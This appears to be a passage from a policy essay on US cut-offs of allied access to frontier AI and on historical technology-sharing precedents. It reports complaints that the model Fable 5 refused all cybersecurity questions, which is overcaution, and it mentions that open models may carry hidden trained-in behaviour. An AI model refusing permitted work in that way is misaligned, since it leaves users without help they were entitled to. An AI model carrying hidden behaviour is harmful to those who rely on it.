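A state's reputation on one issue also mostly did not carry over to others. A state that had given way over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge the next year. Giving way over something else had a much weaker effect on territorial challenges, and that effect narrowly missed statistical significance. A change of leader made no clear difference, so new leaders apparently inherited their predecessors' reputations.

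Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also explain why Press could have looked carefully and found nothing. Before a crisis begins, leaders use an opponent's past behaviour to estimate how much it cares about an issue. Once the crisis starts, officials discuss the estimate and forget where it came from. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister had concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight for a colonial possession. A historian who read only the papers from after the invasion would have found Argentine officials discussing British interests without mentioning Suez. Britain did fight, so the example also shows that such reasoning can go badly wrong.

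Within its limits, this answer to Press is convincing because it removes the sharp contrast between reputation and interests. Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. A sceptic who replied to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks accepted that a state's past behaviour probably influences others, and rejected only the stronger claim that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another.

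The study is less useful for judging promises to allies. It measures resolve, the willingness to risk war, and a state can be resolute in its own quarrels but careless about its promises. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo leave open how far their result extends to reliability. States that give way may also be weak in ways the data do not capture, so challengers may have been reacting to that weakness rather than to the state's record of giving way.

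If the finding about subjects carries over, an American decision to cut off access to a model should affect what allies expect about models much more than what they expect about troops. Poland could reasonably lose confidence in hosted access while still believing the United States would defend it against an invasion.

### What surveys can add

In *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo surveyed South Korean citizens about alliance partners of varying reliability. When the partner was unreliable, respondents trusted the agreement less and wanted less military integration. However, they were reacting to abandonment by their own country's ally. To support Schelling, the same reaction would have to appear after a different country was abandoned by its ally.

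The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 was an event of the second kind for South Koreans and Germans, but it is difficult to interpret. Afghanistan was a partner without a mutual defence commitment, so the withdrawal did not test a treaty like South Korea's. The evacuation was also chaotic, so a German who trusted Washington less that autumn might have doubted its loyalty, its planning or both. A poll question about trust alone cannot separate these doubts. Some allies may have welcomed the withdrawal because it freed American forces for their own region, as one would expect from Henry's argument. A useful survey would include separate questions on whether the decision was right, whether officials carried it out well, and what respondents now expect for their own country.

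Public opinion also matters less for AI access than for troops. Few voters know which model their water company uses, and the officials who decide whether to rely on that model are better informed than survey respondents.

### Ferren's charge against Washington

After the June restrictions, Ferren argued that America's "erratic approach" to AI risks was making its technology less credible abroad. His claim was about American models and the companies and rules behind them, and he did not say that allies had begun to doubt American defence treaties.

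His only direct evidence about allies is one reported remark, Mark Carney's warning to G7 leaders about the danger of relying on American models. A prime minister's view deserves attention, but Canada has its own AI developer, Cohere, and Carney had reasons to favour alternatives before June. The restrictions may have convinced Carney that Washington was less reliable than he had thought, or he may have seen them as a good illustration of something he already believed.

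Allied governments went on signing American initiatives after the June letter, but their signatures that year do not settle whether their expectations changed. The texts committed them to so little that a government that had lost faith in American access could have signed anyway. Contracts and budgets would be better evidence, for example if a ministry had cancelled a plan to build its defences on an American model and given the events of June as the reason.

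A sceptic could also object that Washington broke no promise in June, because it had never promised continued access. But Snyder thought that alliances create a "halo" of expected support around their written obligations, and that allies feel let down when a partner disappoints those expectations. Allied defenders whom Anthropic had vetted in cooperation with the US government could reasonably expect that government not to cut them off ten days later without telling their own governments.

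How much the June decision should have lowered an ally's confidence in Washington depends on which parts of the decision the ally considers. Suppose the ally had been 80% sure that Washington was a reliable guarantor. If a model's safeguards were suspected of having a flaw, a reliable guarantor might pause the model in 70% of cases and an unreliable one in 80%, so the pause alone would lower the ally's belief only to 78%. But if a reliable guarantor would leave out an exemption for vetted allies in only 30% of cases, and an unreliable one in 80%, the missing exemption would lower the belief further, to 57%. If a reliable guarantor would then restore access within three weeks in 90% of cases, and an unreliable one in 60%, restoring access in that time would raise the belief to 66%. That would still be too low for an ally that needs to be more than 70% sure.

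The result depends on how the ally explains the missing exemption. If the ally thinks that even a reliable guarantor would have forgotten its allies in 60% of such emergencies, because officials were rushing to write a letter, its belief stays at almost exactly 80%. Ferren's claim is therefore strongest if Washington considered allied defenders and excluded them, and much weaker if nobody thought of them. The public record does not establish which happened.

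The comparison with other states that LeVeck and Narang recommend helps little here. The United States was the only government withdrawing a frontier model from its allies in June, which would normally make its decision more revealing. But hardly any other government had such a model, so allies could not see what a reliable guarantor would have done in the same position.

In September the White House asked developers to hold new models back from Britain's testers, which gave allies a second cut-off to consider. Two cut-offs are stronger evidence of Washington's character than one if the decisions were independent. If both followed from a settled policy of putting American agencies first, as an unnamed official said of the September request, the second confirmed the policy but added little evidence about Washington's character. An ally that knows the policy can at least plan for a delay.

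### Reliability, competence and restraint

"Erratic" is mainly a criticism of competence. A government has a reputation for reliability if others expect it to keep its promises, and for competence if they expect it to do what it intends. The June order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans, so an observer could conclude that Commerce did not know how the service worked.

An ally can lose access because Washington chooses to cut it off or because Washington does so by mistake. If Norway is 90% sure that Washington wants to keep it connected, but sees a 20% chance of a mistaken cut-off, the chance that access holds is 72%. Even if sincere American assurances removed all doubt about Washington's wishes, that chance would rise only to 80%. Cutting the chance of a mistake to 5% would instead raise it to about 86%. If allies mostly doubt American competence, Washington would gain more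 credibility by keeping a list of allied users and checking it before each restriction than by making another declaration.

*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that breaking a security commitment can harm a state in ways that go beyond exclusion from future treaties. States joined security institutions after the Second World War partly to signal restraint, meaning that they would not use their power to exploit or threaten others. When a state violates its commitments, others may see it as dangerous. The article lists three historical consequences: alliances against the violator, arms buildups by rival states, and the loss of informal cooperation.

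The events of June are weak evidence that Washington lacks restraint. It is not known to have asked allied governments for any concession in return for the models, and it lifted the controls after Anthropic, not an ally, agreed to new terms. A threat to cut off European ministries from the models unless Brussels changed its technology laws would be far more damaging, even if Washington never carried it out. Allies could then regard every model they adopted as a future means of pressure. Informal cooperation would probably suffer first, because an allied testing institute can share less with its American counterpart without breaking any agreement.

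Reliability and restraint are separate qualities in a guarantor. If Washington rarely cut off allies' access, but always did so to extract something from them, it would look fairly reliable but quite unrestrained. If it never used access as a bargaining tool but often interrupted it by accident, allies would have little to fear from its intentions but would still have good reason to keep a backup system.

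### The government's reputation and the companies'

Ferren also blames the developers. He mentions the hidden limits for which Anthropic apologised, and complaints that Fable 5 refused every question about cybersecurity and sent users to weaker models. Anthropic made those decisions about its own product, and an ally could respond by moving to OpenAI or Google.

Changing supplier gives much less protection against an order from Washington, which can restrict any American developer. Anthropic's compliance in June should hardly have affected its own reputation, because almost any company facing criminal penalties would have complied, as in the row of the table where 90% and 95% of guarantors cut access. An ally could learn more about Anthropic that month from the hidden limits and from how openly the company explained them.

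Governments and companies can damage each other's reputations when outsiders cannot tell who made a decision, as happened to Britain's testers with Mythos 5.1. An innocent party then cannot easily clear itself, so a developer with good relations abroad has its own reason to want Washington to make its orders public.

Allies may also draw conclusions from how Washington treats American companies. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* argues that leaders can earn an international reputation for resolve through domestic choices, and cites a report that one of Ronald Reagan's domestic decisions impressed Soviet officials. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in March 2026 could have changed what foreign ministries expect of Washington, although it involved no ally.

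The same article reports growing agreement among scholars that both states and their leaders have reputations. An ally that blames the present administration for June might therefore trust a new president more. But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no fresh start for new leaders in military disputes, and the legal power that Commerce used will still exist after the next election.

For companies, Ferren proposes federal benchmarks for AI security tools, so that customers can check developers' claims about performance. If officials repeated the tests on the service that customers actually receive, an ally would be more likely to notice that a company had weakened its model. For government restrictions, he asks for transparent and consistent decisions. These would help an ally that doubts American competence, but a government could still consistently put its allies last.

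## Precedents in nuclear weapons, export controls and submarines

Most research on broken promises between allies concerns wars and treaties, not technology. But the United States has shared sensitive technology with its allies, and withheld it from them, since the Second World War. Five cases are similar enough to frontier AI to be useful: atomic research, the Skybolt missile, Western export controls, the F-35 fighter and the AUKUS submarines. In each, officials worried that an ally that lost access would build its own version, or that a favour to one ally would upset another.

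### Atomic research with Britain, 1943–1958

In Quebec in August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to pool their countries' atomic research. Under Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), scientists working on the same part of the project would exchange information fully, but information about large plants would be shared under case-by-case arrangements. Neither country would use the bomb against others without its partner's consent. Churchill let the American president decide what Britain would gain from commercial uses after the war.

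In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration on atomic energy should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Arneson's State Department paper, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes how that promise was not kept. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers called for "full and effective cooperation". Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, thought this entitled Britain to American help with its own atomic plants, since it had given up its atomic work at home to join the American project. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science.

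Congress ended the argument in August 1946 by passing the McMahon Act. The act barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed (Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946). Passing on secret data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. Only treaties approved by the Senate and international agreements later approved by Congress could override the act, and the wartime promises were neither. Congress did not know that it was overriding one of those promises, the Quebec Agreement, which it learned of only in 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Congress could likewise unknowingly override a president's private promise to give an ally access to AI.

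The McMahon Act probably did not drive Britain to build its own bomb, because British preparations began before the act passed. Brown's chapter, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, traces contingency plans for making plutonium to September 1945, and ministers approved a reactor that December. *What's the Context?* (2022), on the British government's history blog, describes the January 1947 decision to develop a weapon as formalising what many people had assumed since Hiroshima. Ministers wanted a deterrent and NATO did not yet exist, though they knew that the country could not afford the project. The act probably made the British bomb slower and more expensive to build, and made ministers more certain that they needed it. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

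Britain had uranium to bargain with. Arneson writes that from July 1946 the two countries divided new uranium ore equally, and that Britain built up far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. Washington reopened talks in November 1947, largely to obtain the ore. Under the arrangement of January 1948, the United States got most of the uranium, and Britain gave up the Quebec Agreement, including its say over the use of the bomb. In return, Britain received information in nine areas, though less than it wanted. The Netherlands and Japan, which supply machines and materials for making AI chips, could learn from this that control of a scarce input can get Washington to negotiate, but that an ally can still end up with a poor deal.

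Later talks on closer cooperation collapsed after Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in its atomic programme, as a Soviet spy in 1950. Britain regained full cooperation by showing that it could build both atomic and hydrogen bombs without American help, and only after the Soviet Union had launched its Sputnik satellite. Congress amended the law on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. In his *Memorandum Concerning Proposed Agreement With the United Kingdom*, Eisenhower (1958) approved the agreement and noted that Britain had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". He also approved the transfer of a submarine reactor and ten years' fuel.

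The 1958 agreement has lasted far longer than the wartime ones. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) reports that an amendment signed in July 2024 removed the end date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment. The British defence minister Luke Pollard confirmed to Parliament that the whole agreement had been "enduring" since November 2024 (Pollard (2025), in *USA: Military Alliances*).

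John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, met Charles de Gaulle in Paris two days after the signing. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1958), Dulles offered to work out a plan under which NATO could use American nuclear weapons at once if the Soviets attacked, and to help France with submarine propulsion. De Gaulle answered that France would have its own bomb and had to control any nuclear weapons on its soil.

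By the spring of 1959, de Gaulle was refusing nuclear warheads for seven American fighter squadrons based in France. One of his grievances was that France lacked the nuclear status of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records the new secretary of state, Christian Herter, explaining that American law left Washington "helpless to share secrets with France" until France had proved its own capability. Eisenhower called such limits senseless and said the United States shared secrets freely with Britain. Under that law, an ally could earn American help by developing its own nuclear weapons, which Washington was trying to persuade most of its allies not to do.

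The French government had already ordered preparations for a nuclear test in April 1958, before the British agreement, so its programme did not start out of jealousy. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1959), a French diplomat told the Americans in 1959 that de Gaulle expected intercontinental missiles to make the United States more reluctant to use nuclear weapons in Europe's defence. The favour to Britain worsened an existing quarrel between France and the United States.

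Britain could build an atomic bomb alone partly because its scientists had worked on the American one and brought their knowledge home. Users of a hosted AI model learn almost nothing about how to build one, so an ally that lost access would start much further behind than Britain did in 1946.

### Skybolt, Polaris and de Gaulle's refusal

In 1960 the United States offered Britain Skybolt, a bomber-launched ballistic missile that was still in development. Britain cancelled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, and planned to rely on Skybolt. By December 1962, the Kennedy administration wanted to cancel Skybolt because it was late and over budget. The White House's record of a meeting that month, *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962), shows that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, planned to present the cancellation to the British as a technical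 decision and offer them three alternatives.

For Britain, however, it was a political crisis. President Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, spent much of a four-day meeting at Nassau in the Bahamas discussing it. According to the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy offered to split the remaining cost of developing Skybolt equally. Macmillan declined because he doubted the missile would work. He also turned down Hound Dog, another air-launched missile. They settled on Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. The United States would supply the missiles, and Britain would build the submarines and warheads.

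Kennedy wanted the British submarines assigned to NATO. Macmillan agreed but insisted on an exception for cases in which "supreme national interests" were at stake. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from Nassau records him objecting that the American draft did not give him the "British force" he needed. Kennedy responded by reading aloud from that morning's Washington Post to show the opposition he faced at home. The exception stayed in the agreement. An ally negotiating over AI might want similar wording to protect its use of a model in an emergency, when its priorities and Washington's might differ.

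After the United States cancelled Skybolt, Britain got a better, submarine-launched missile. It had already spent $28 million on Skybolt and would need perhaps $1 billion more for the submarines, by Time magazine's estimate. Time expected no working fleet before 1970, but the first submarine went on patrol in 1968. Britain has relied on American missiles for its nuclear deterrent ever since, so the cancellation made it more dependent on the United States.

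Kennedy offered France Polaris on similar terms. *Time* reported that officials could not make the terms identical without drastic changes in US law, because France would almost certainly need American help to make its warheads small enough. De Gaulle refused in January 1963. In *Conférence de presse de Charles De Gaulle* (Courrière, 1963), he said that France had neither the submarines to launch the missiles nor the warheads to fit them, and that nobody, even in America, could say whether or when the United States would use its nuclear weapons to defend Europe.

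At the same press conference, de Gaulle vetoed Britain's entry into the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union. Historians have often blamed the Nassau deal for the veto. Alain Peyrefitte, then de Gaulle's information minister, rejects this explanation in his memoir, *C'était de Gaulle* (1994). He cites records of 19 December 1962, two days before the Nassau agreement, as proof that de Gaulle had already made up his mind. Peyrefitte was loyal to de Gaulle, but a dated record is better evidence than the order of public events. He accepts, though, that de Gaulle later saw Nassau as confirming his decision.

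France had a more specific reason for resentment. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Nuclear Sharing'* (1960) records American officials discussing, in August 1960, a French offer of full cooperation in NATO in return for Polaris missiles without warheads. Britain received Polaris missiles two years later, after its own programme had failed. By the time Washington made France an offer, de Gaulle was committed to building everything in France.

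Washington also worried that West Germany would want the same status as Britain and France. It proposed a Multilateral Force, which Time described as 25 surface ships with Polaris missiles and crews from several NATO countries. The United States would keep final control over firing. West Germany gave the plan restrained support, and France objected that it would start West Germany on the way to becoming a nuclear power.

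At Nassau, Britain had promised its "best endeavours" to create such a force. It later told its allies that it had met its specific obligation by assigning bombers to NATO and pledging its future submarines, according to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. The Johnson administration stopped pressing for the fleet at the end of 1964, and nobody built it. NATO instead gave West Germany a seat on a new Nuclear Planning Group, where members discuss nuclear policy. Signatories to the Pax Silica Declaration promise to "endeavor to provide" access, which leaves them just as much room to do very little.

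A replacement AI model would protect an ally less well than Polaris protected Britain. British submarine crews could fire their missiles without asking Washington each time, but Washington could withdraw the replacement model as well as the original. The ally would also have less time to adjust. Britain's bombers remained useful for several years after the US cancelled Skybolt, whereas Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order of June 2026.

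### CoCom and the propeller machines

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee in Paris. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They promised to keep listed weapons, nuclear goods and civilian technology with military uses from the Soviet bloc and, for much of the period, from China. They made these promises without a treaty, and each government put the lists into its own law and enforced them with its own customs officers.

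CoCom worked by consensus. If a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland, France had to ask the other members for an exception, and any one of them could block it. Members also had to agree unanimously on changes to the lists, so the lists lagged behind the technology. A country that lost patience could stop complying. In 1957 Britain abandoned CoCom's stricter rules for China, and most other members soon did the same.

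The best-known breach involved Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine sold a Leningrad shipyard large computer-controlled machines for shaping submarine propellers, and Kongsberg supplied the controllers. Well-shaped propellers make less noise, so the submarines are harder to find. The exporters had described the machines as simpler models on their licence applications. An employee of a Japanese trading company informed CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials accepted Toshiba Machine's denials, and the case became public only in 1987.

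Angry members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress imposed three-year trade penalties on the companies. Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports and hired more inspectors. Norwegian police found that companies in other CoCom countries had made similar sales. How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is disputed, because its submarines were already getting quieter and an American spy ring had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could track them.

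The case supports the view that a group of allies is only as secure as its weakest member. The allies had to rely on Japanese and Norwegian officials to check paperwork that those officials had little reason to doubt. They would rely in the same way on a Singaporean inspector looking for smuggled AI chips. The sale of the propeller machines stayed hidden for years, even though engineers had to travel to Leningrad to install them. Theft of model weights could be harder still to detect, because a thief can copy them without moving anything that a customs officer could see.

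CoCom restricted sales to its members' enemies, but American export controls also affected allies. In the 1960s Washington refused to license large American computers for France's nuclear weapons programme. France launched a national computer plan in 1966 and created a state-backed manufacturer, CII, partly because of this refusal and partly because an American company had recently bought control of the country's leading computer maker. CII never caught up with IBM, and the money and political support for the effort ran out within ten years. In 1976 CII merged into a company that was partly American-owned. The American refusal may be the closest precedent for withholding AI from an ally, because it involved computing power.

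### The F-35 and the limits of owning a copy

The United States invited allies to help pay for developing the F-35 fighter. Britain, the only partner in the top tier, contributed about $2 billion. Italy and the Netherlands joined the second tier, while Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey paid less and joined the third. Partners in higher tiers had more say in the design, and companies in all eight countries could compete for work. Other governments, including Israel, Japan and South Korea, later bought the aircraft without being full partners.

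Paying more did not give Britain everything it wanted. In 2006 it threatened to leave the programme unless it could operate and upgrade its aircraft independently, and Washington promised it could. But in 2009 American officials said no partner would receive the software's source code. Partners depend on shared supplies of spare parts, American software updates, and data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. Britain and Australia prepare their files together in a laboratory on an American air base in Florida.

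Turkey lost its place in the F-35 programme in July 2019 after it took delivery of a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that the system would help Russia learn how to detect the aircraft. Turkey's role as a supplier delayed the separation but did not prevent it. Turkish companies were making more than 900 of the aircraft's parts, and the Pentagon kept buying some of them until it found other suppliers.

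After Washington expelled it from the F-35 program, Turkey put more effort into its own fighter, the Kaan, which it had begun developing years earlier. The Kaan first flew in February 2024, but the early aircraft use American engines. Turkey also ordered Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain in 2025. It has therefore mostly spread its dependence across several suppliers rather than ended it.

Other buyers reconsidered the risks of relying on Washington. After the United States suspended intelligence-sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, European politicians asked whether it could disable their F-35s remotely. The Pentagon's programme office denied that any "kill switch" existed, but the United States could achieve much the same result more slowly by withholding parts and updates.

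An American sale to one country has also worried another. In 2020 the Trump administration agreed to sell F-35s to the United Arab Emirates, and Israel sought assurances that it would keep its military advantage in the region. Israel was worried about its neighbour having the same aircraft, not about how Washington had treated Israel itself. The sale later stalled over American conditions.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) expects AI to follow this pattern, with allies receiving delayed, monitored or limited versions of American models. It also identifies the main difference, which is that a fighter is "largely fixed once delivered", while the provider can keep changing a hosted model. The F-35's need for updates makes this contrast less sharp, but an air force cut off from American support could still fly its aircraft the next day, while a ministry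 cut off from a hosted model would lose it immediately. The article proposes that allies with better access accept common security standards, incident reporting and limits on passing the technology on, in exchange for protection against abrupt withdrawal. Turkey's expulsion suggests that such a deal should also specify which dealings with rivals would end it.

### AUKUS and the French contract

In September 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States announced that they would help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The United States had shared this technology only with Britain, under the 1958 agreement. Australia is due to buy at least three American submarines from the early 2030s, and then to build a new type that Britain is designing. It is also paying the United States about $3 billion to expand American shipyards.

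The AUKUS commitments are much firmer than anything allies have written about AI, but the partners can still back out. Before transferring a submarine, the US president must certify to Congress that the sale will not degrade America's undersea forces. Any of the three countries can withdraw from their 2024 nuclear propulsion agreement with a year's notice. The Pentagon spent the second half of 2025 reviewing the plan, although President Trump endorsed it in October. Australia will not know whether the United States has kept its main promise, to sell it submarines, until the first one is due.

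Australia cancelled a programme worth about A$90 billion to buy 12 conventional submarines from France, and French ministers learned of it only shortly before the announcement. France recalled its ambassadors from Washington and Canberra, and its foreign minister called the decision a stab in the back. President Biden later admitted the handling was "clumsy". Australia paid the French shipbuilder about A$830 million in compensation in 2022, and relations recovered. France was angry about both the lost contract and the secrecy. Washington could probably have reduced the anger over the secrecy by consulting France earlier, but not the anger over the contract.

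South Korea had wanted nuclear-powered submarines for years, and in October 2025 Trump said it could build one. He might have agreed without AUKUS, but after helping Australia, the United States could no longer argue that it shared this technology only with Britain.

Pillar II of AUKUS covers AI, quantum computing, hypersonic weapons and other advanced technology. In a 2023 trial in England, the three member countries exchanged AI models and retrained them while drones were in flight. The governments controlled these small military models, so they didn't need a frontier developer's permission to exchange them. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain from licensing.

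Since then, the exemption has sped up progress less than intended. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, found that a sizeable share of sensitive defence trade still needs a licence. Slow security clearances keep specialists from starting work, and companies with branches in all three countries often cannot discuss sensitive subjects internally because each country classifies information differently. The institute also warns that Pentagon officials may gradually become cautious again. AUKUS partners still have these problems despite leaders' backing, new laws and decades of shared intelligence work, so a working group under the San Francisco Declaration is likely to have more.

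Hosted access would avoid some of these problems, but joint research on frontier models would not, because it would require sharing the kind of knowledge that AUKUS officials find hardest to release.

### When allies build and when they object

The table sets out what each case shows about the two fears.

| Case | What an ally lost | What it built afterwards | Which other partner objected |
|---|---|---|---|
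| Atomic research | Britain lost American information in 1946 | A bomb it had already been planning | France, after the 1958 agreement |
| Skybolt | Britain lost a missile still in development | Submarines and warheads for an American replacement | France |
| CoCom and related controls | France's weapons programme lost access to large American computers | A state-backed computer maker that did not last | None over a favour in the episodes described |
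| F-35 | Turkey lost the aircraft | A fighter it had already begun, with American engines | Israel, over the planned sale to the Emirates |
| AUKUS | Australia has lost nothing so far | Not tested | France, over its cancelled contract |

Losing access did not by itself lead any of these allies to start a major weapons programme from nothing. Britain and Turkey already had projects that became more urgent, and Britain accepted a substitute when Kennedy offered a good one. The French computer plan comes closest to a new programme, though it had other causes. An ally that is already paying for its own AI models is therefore more likely than one without any to respond to a cut-off by spending more.

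These cases probably overstate how often allies that lose access build their own technology, because historians rarely write about allies that did nothing. The allies in these cases also lost access for years, whereas the American restrictions on AI in 2026 ended within weeks. A brief interruption might lead a ministry to buy a backup system but not lead its government to fund a national model.

The second fear has better support, since favours caused trouble in at least three of the five cases. But the partners that objected had something specific at stake. France had asked for the missiles that Britain received and had signed the contract that Australia cancelled, while Israel feared losing an advantage over its neighbours. Most other NATO members accepted Britain's Polaris missiles without a similar dispute. If Washington gave Britain's AI testers early access, objections would most likely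 come from a government that had asked for the same access and been refused.

These objections seldom changed American policy. The United States still supplied Polaris missiles to Britain and went ahead with AUKUS, and Israel sought compensation more than a veto. The objections mostly used up time and goodwill, including two years of diplomacy over a Multilateral Force that nobody was eager to join.

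### Why AI is not like the bomb

People who work on AI policy look to nuclear precedents because both technologies need rare and expensive equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that large training runs are physical, costly and easy to detect. He counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear-related goods that supplier countries control. On that basis he proposes an AI version of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries could import advanced chips only if they regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard.

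Belfield accepts that the comparison depends on computing power continuing to drive progress. It would weaken if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for training, or if developers could spread training across many small sites. Even if neither happens, the comparison fits training a model better than using one. A state needs new uranium or plutonium for every bomb, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost.

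A nuclear test is also more lasting proof of a country's ability than a frontier AI model. Britain became a nuclear power when it exploded its first bomb, and by 1958 American officials could cite its record as grounds for sharing more. An ally that trained a frontier model this year could fall behind next year. If Washington adopted a "substantial progress" test for AI, an ally might qualify for access and then lose it without any change in its loyalty or security.

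Finally, civilians use frontier models but not nuclear weapons. Congress could ban sharing in the McMahon Act of 1946 without disrupting hospitals or water companies in allied countries, but an equally broad rule on frontier models would do much more damage to allies and to the American companies that sell to them. Washington therefore has a reason to be more selective than Congress was, though its order of June 2026 covered every foreign user of two models.

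## What allies build when they doubt the promise

An ally that doubts an American promise of access can hedge by using American AI while keeping an alternative in case the promise fails. In the earlier example, an ally needed to be more than 70% sure of its access before relying on an American model, because it would lose 20 units in a cut-off. Suppose it can pay 2 units a year for a backup that would reduce that loss to 5. Using the American model with the backup is its best choice if it puts the chance of keeping access between about 53% and 87%. Above 87%, the backup costs more than it saves, and below 53%, the ally does better with its own weaker system alone. A backup can therefore lead a doubtful ally to use more American AI, because the ally would lose less in a cut-off.

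### Four ways to hedge

A government can pay for a national model, build one jointly with other states, buy from several foreign suppliers, or download open models, whose weights nobody can take back.

Training a leading model is the expensive route. In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026, on a computing cluster costing $5.7 billion, and $2.8 billion in 2027, on a cluster costing $10.8 billion. A leading developer may pay for several such runs in a year. They urge caution about these figures and note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5–10 billion by 2026. They place national champions behind the frontier but don't estimate by how many months.

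The lag of open models is easier to estimate but still disputed. RUSI wrote in June 2026 that the widely cited figure of some months is poorly proven. Some open models were closing in on the frontier in cyber tests, although closed models still led in the hardest work of exploiting flaws. A month later, the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reported that the best Chinese models could do most of what Claude Fable 5 does but were unlikely to match Claude Mythos 5 soon. An allied cyber agency that wants a model like Mythos 5 therefore faces a longer lag than a ministry that wants help with drafting and coding.

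Buying from several leading suppliers involves no lag while access lasts, but the best ones are all American. Suppose that in a given year each supplier has a 5% chance of failing an ally for its own reasons, and that Washington has a 5% chance of restricting them all. With one supplier, the ally has a 9.8% chance of losing access. A second supplier reduces that to 5.2%, and a third only to 5.0%, because adding American suppliers doesn't protect the ally from a restriction that covers all of them.

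| Hedge | Cost to the ally | Likely lag | Who could stop it | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National model | Billions at the frontier, far less for a specialised model | Behind the frontier, by an uncertain margin | Chip suppliers, by refusing the next generation | A small developer has to guard valuable weights |
| Jointly owned model | Billions, shared among members | Unknown, since nobody has built one | Other members and chip suppliers | More sites and staff with access to the weights |
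| Several foreign suppliers | Subscriptions, plus the work of making systems interchangeable | None while access lasts | The developers and their governments | More companies handle sensitive data |
| Open models | Chips and staff to run them | Probably months, longer for advanced cyber work | Nobody, for a copy already downloaded | Attackers can use the same model, and it may contain hidden flaws |

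Many of the most popular open models are Chinese. According to RUSI, Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Singapore's national programme builds on them. A ministry that runs Qwen on its own machines sends no data to China, but it cannot easily rule out hidden behaviour that the developer trained into the model. It might accept that risk for translating forms but not for defending a power grid.

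### What allies had begun before June 2026

Most of the best-known programmes cannot be effects of the American order of 12 June, because they began earlier.

| Programme | Start | Before 12 June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's GENIAC support for model developers | February 2024 | Yes |
| Canada's sovereign computing strategy | December 2024 | Yes |
| Helsing-Mistral defence alliance | February 2025 | Yes |
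| EU AI gigafactories | Announced February 2025, formal call July 2026 | Announced before, opened after |
| South Korea's national model competition | Teams chosen August 2025 | Yes |
| First awards from Britain's Sovereign AI unit | April 2026 | Yes |
| EU technological sovereignty package | 3 June 2026 | Yes, by nine days |
| Lumen Sovereign, a planned British model | 8 June 2026 | Yes, by four days |
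| Franco-German defence software | July 2026 | No |

The EU package was already familiar in Brussels when it appeared. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that the Commission had postponed it several times. The package combines two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, with an open-source strategy and an energy plan. Its headline sums, including €200 billion for data centres by 2036, are mostly targets for combined public and private investment.

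The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act deals most directly with cut-offs. The German article *Cloud* describes the Act's four levels of protection for government data. Level 1 requires storage in European data centres, and the Commission expects it to be enough for 70% of the data. The remaining 30% or so would need level 2 or higher, where no state outside the EU may be able to switch the service off remotely. Level 3 adds European ownership, control and staff.

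This would protect access to the cloud service better than access to the model. A certified European data centre could keep running an open model regardless of orders from Washington, but it would still depend on Anthropic's willingness and ability to supply a closed one.

The cost of the act is disputed. The Commission's upper estimate is €18 billion, while a think-tank study puts it at €115 billion over ten years, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. A trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for the study. Much of the difference comes from the cost of rewriting software and the assumption that the rules would spread to private companies. That assumption became more plausible in November. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed covering critical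 activities of private operators in sectors such as energy and health. Parliament has not yet adopted a position.

Britain's plan comes closer to a national model. Cosine, a London company founded in 2023, intends to train Lumen Sovereign from scratch on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, and have it ready by the end of 2026. Customers would run it on their own machines. According to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026), BAE Systems, BT, Lloyds and others have signed memoranda to help design the model. The memoranda are not agreements to buy it.

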